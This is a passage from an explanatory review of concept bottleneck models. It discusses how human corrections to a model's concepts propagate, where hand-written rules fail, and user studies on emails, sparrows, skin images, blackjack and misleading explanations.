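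The conditions were favourable, however, because Chen and Zhao generated the digit pairs from a causal graph they had defined, and the corrections again came from true labels. They also set α to 0.9 for the altered images, which makes the model rely mostly on the graph, although 0.3 worked best on ordinary images. A system in use would need some way to detect whether an image is altered in order to choose α.

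A more basic difficulty is that the circuit treats a correction as an action in the world. Closing a lane doesn't create roadworks, so correcting "lane closed" provides no evidence for "roadworks" in this model. But a person who makes that correction is only reporting that the lane is closed, and the report does make roadworks more likely. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which describes a similar method, counts the restriction as an advantage because it stops corrections from spreading along accidental correlations. Both sets of experiments corrected causes before effects, so they don't show how much the restriction reduces accuracy when a person notices an effect first.

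### Which problems remain with hand-written rules

A strict bottleneck with hand-written rules avoids leakage poisoning, because noise can reach the decision only through the concepts. Unfamiliar combinations of concept values are also less of a problem, because the rule wasn't fitted to the classifier's output. If the rule is right, correcting every concept gives the right decision.

Offsetting errors remain, as the pedestrian example shows. A classifier that misses 5 percent of pedestrians and falsely reports a red light in 5 percent of images makes both errors in 1 in 400 images that show only a pedestrian, if the errors are independent. If it has learned the shortcut that swaps the two concepts, it makes both errors in every such image.

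With the stop rule, at least, only one kind of correction is dangerous. Marking another hazard as present can never change "stop" to "go", but removing one can. An interface could therefore ask the reader to check for other hazards before it accepts a removal. With a parity rule, both kinds can be dangerous, because if two errors cancel out, correcting either one alone makes the answer wrong.

Weighted model counting also doesn't update related concepts when a person corrects one. In the example of the red shape that is either a light or a pedestrian's coat, if a person rules out the light, there must be a pedestrian, so the probability of "stop" should rise from 0.75 to 1. Instead, the pedestrian score stays at 0.5, and the calculated probability of "stop" falls to 0.5. A model that assigns probabilities to whole combinations of concepts, such as Park's model with hidden classes, could also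 update the pedestrian score.

Correcting a concept to its true value can also expose a fault in the rule. Suppose the rule says to stop at a red light, with no exception for a police officer waving traffic on, and the classifier has learned to report no red light in that case. Someone who corrects the classifier's report then makes the car stop when it should go.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested what happens when people make the corrections. They ran two online studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The models used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows, with a learned linear second step.

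Each participant classified ten items and received one of four kinds of support. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Model's answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
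| Model's answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. For the sparrows, only the two kinds with concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone. The best groups scored 83 percent, while anyone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 80 percent.

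Seeing the concepts reduced over-reliance on the model for emails but not for sparrows. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who also saw the concepts. For sparrows, the published averages imply that when the model was wrong, people without support were right about 69 percent of the time, those who saw its answer about 55 percent, and those who could also read the concepts about 50 percent. People who could change the concepts scored 60 percent. The sparrow differences were not statistically significant, and rounding makes the implied figures uncertain by several points.

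Participants were more likely to change wrong concept values than right ones, but they missed most of the errors. They changed 22 percent of the wrong values and 9 percent of the right ones for the emails, and 33 percent and 5 percent for the sparrows. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Some of the missed email errors were probably matters of opinion, because two of the researchers who labelled the emails by hand agreed on only 74 percent of the concepts, compared with 90 percent for the sparrows.

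Changing concepts was associated with better answers only for the sparrows. Participants were right on 88 percent of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79 percent of the others. For the emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent. Leaving out people who never changed a concept raises the last sparrow group's score to 86 percent, which is significantly better than the model's answer alone, but only just (p = 0.049).

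That comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because people who used the feature may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for the emails. This is a fair reply, but care may matter more when the concepts are visible.

In the sparrow study, the researchers also removed 38 percent of the people they had recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those failures were in the group without support, so the people left in that group were probably unusually attentive, and the study may understate how much support helps.

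People were more confident about the sparrows when they could change concepts than when they had no support, but they were no more confident about the emails. Overall trust in the model didn't differ between the kinds of support, but people who made changes were less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice. This may be a healthy reaction, since they had looked at the model's errors.

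Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a model's correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of sparrow photographs that the model classified correctly, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 among people who could only read the concepts. People who could change the concepts showed no such drop. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, but the drop in the read-only group was not, so the effect needs a larger test.

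Neither study used hand-written rules. Participants knew which answer each concept supported, but not how much weight it had. They were told that the same detected concepts could lead to different answers, because the model also used the strength of each score. With thresholded concepts and a short rule, participants could have worked out in advance what effect a change would have. That might have encouraged them to check the concepts, or made them trust the record more.

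### Dermatologists and blackjack players

An earlier pair of studies gives a less favourable picture of corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The model was right on 70 percent of the images, and the doctors could change its 22 concepts with sliders. Seven of them made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who didn't.

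The doctors agreed with the model 81.8 percent of the time on images where they changed nothing, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust in a model with 70 percent accuracy. They agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time on images where they made changes. The researchers conclude that interventions helped the doctors judge how far to trust the model. But the doctors may have used the sliders mainly when they already disagreed with the model.

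In the other study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Seeing the concepts significantly increased their share of correct moves, from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with the more accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with the less accurate one. Correcting the concepts did not significantly improve their play further, but players who made corrections agreed with the model more often (86.7 against 77.1 percent). Furby and colleagues warn that this can turn into over-trust.

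People's corrections worked less well than Koh and colleagues' simulated ones. In the skin study and with the less accurate blackjack model, people's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's decisions generally didn't improve, except with that blackjack model. One reason is that people also moved the sliders to see how the model reacted, which accounted for nearly half of the changes in the skin study. Bogani and colleagues add that sliders are confusing for yes-or-no concepts and that groups of 13 players are small.

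Other studies that Furby and colleagues review also have mixed results. In a system that recommends documents, users' edits to concept values improved the accuracy of recommendations by 20 to 47 percent. Users had supplied some of those concepts themselves, so they probably knew the right values. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024), people who labelled images with fixed help from a model were right 73.57 percent of the time, compared with 72.68 percent for those who could choose which parts of the image the model used. Participants often agreed with the model whether or not it was right.

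### Do people notice a wrong explanation?

A clear rule may not make a model's mistakes easier to catch. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) cites an experiment in which explanations in the form of rules made people rely more on an AI system, even when its advice was wrong. One possible reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine what the explanation says.

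Professional expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Some of the unfavourable evidence concerns explanations fitted to a model after training, which may misdescribe how it works. A concept bottleneck avoids that problem, but its users may not make better decisions as a result. The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that, in studies comparing the two approaches, models designed to be interpretable had no significant advantage over explanations added later.

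Wrong explanations can also make people worse at a task, even after they stop using the AI system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. In one, the explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. In another, people who had worked with incorrect explanations of architectural styles were also worse at the task when they later did it without the AI system.

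Baer and colleagues' own experiment varied how wrong the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs with highlighting meant to mark the part that a simulated AI system used, then asked them to predict the system's answers. The highlighting overlapped with the correct part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 percent than at 100, and the result at 85 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the system had used.

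Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. If the same is true of decision records, asking readers whether they understand a record won't reveal whether its concept values are misleading them. Named concepts are quite different from highlighted graphs, though, because a reader can look at a photograph and check whether it shows a red light.

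That check takes time, and the length of the list affects whether people are willing to do it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts on 125 people. According to Furby and colleagues, participants preferred to see no more than 32. Koh and colleagues' bird models use 112 concepts and get three or four wrong per photograph on average, so a reader would have to check about 30 concepts to find each error.
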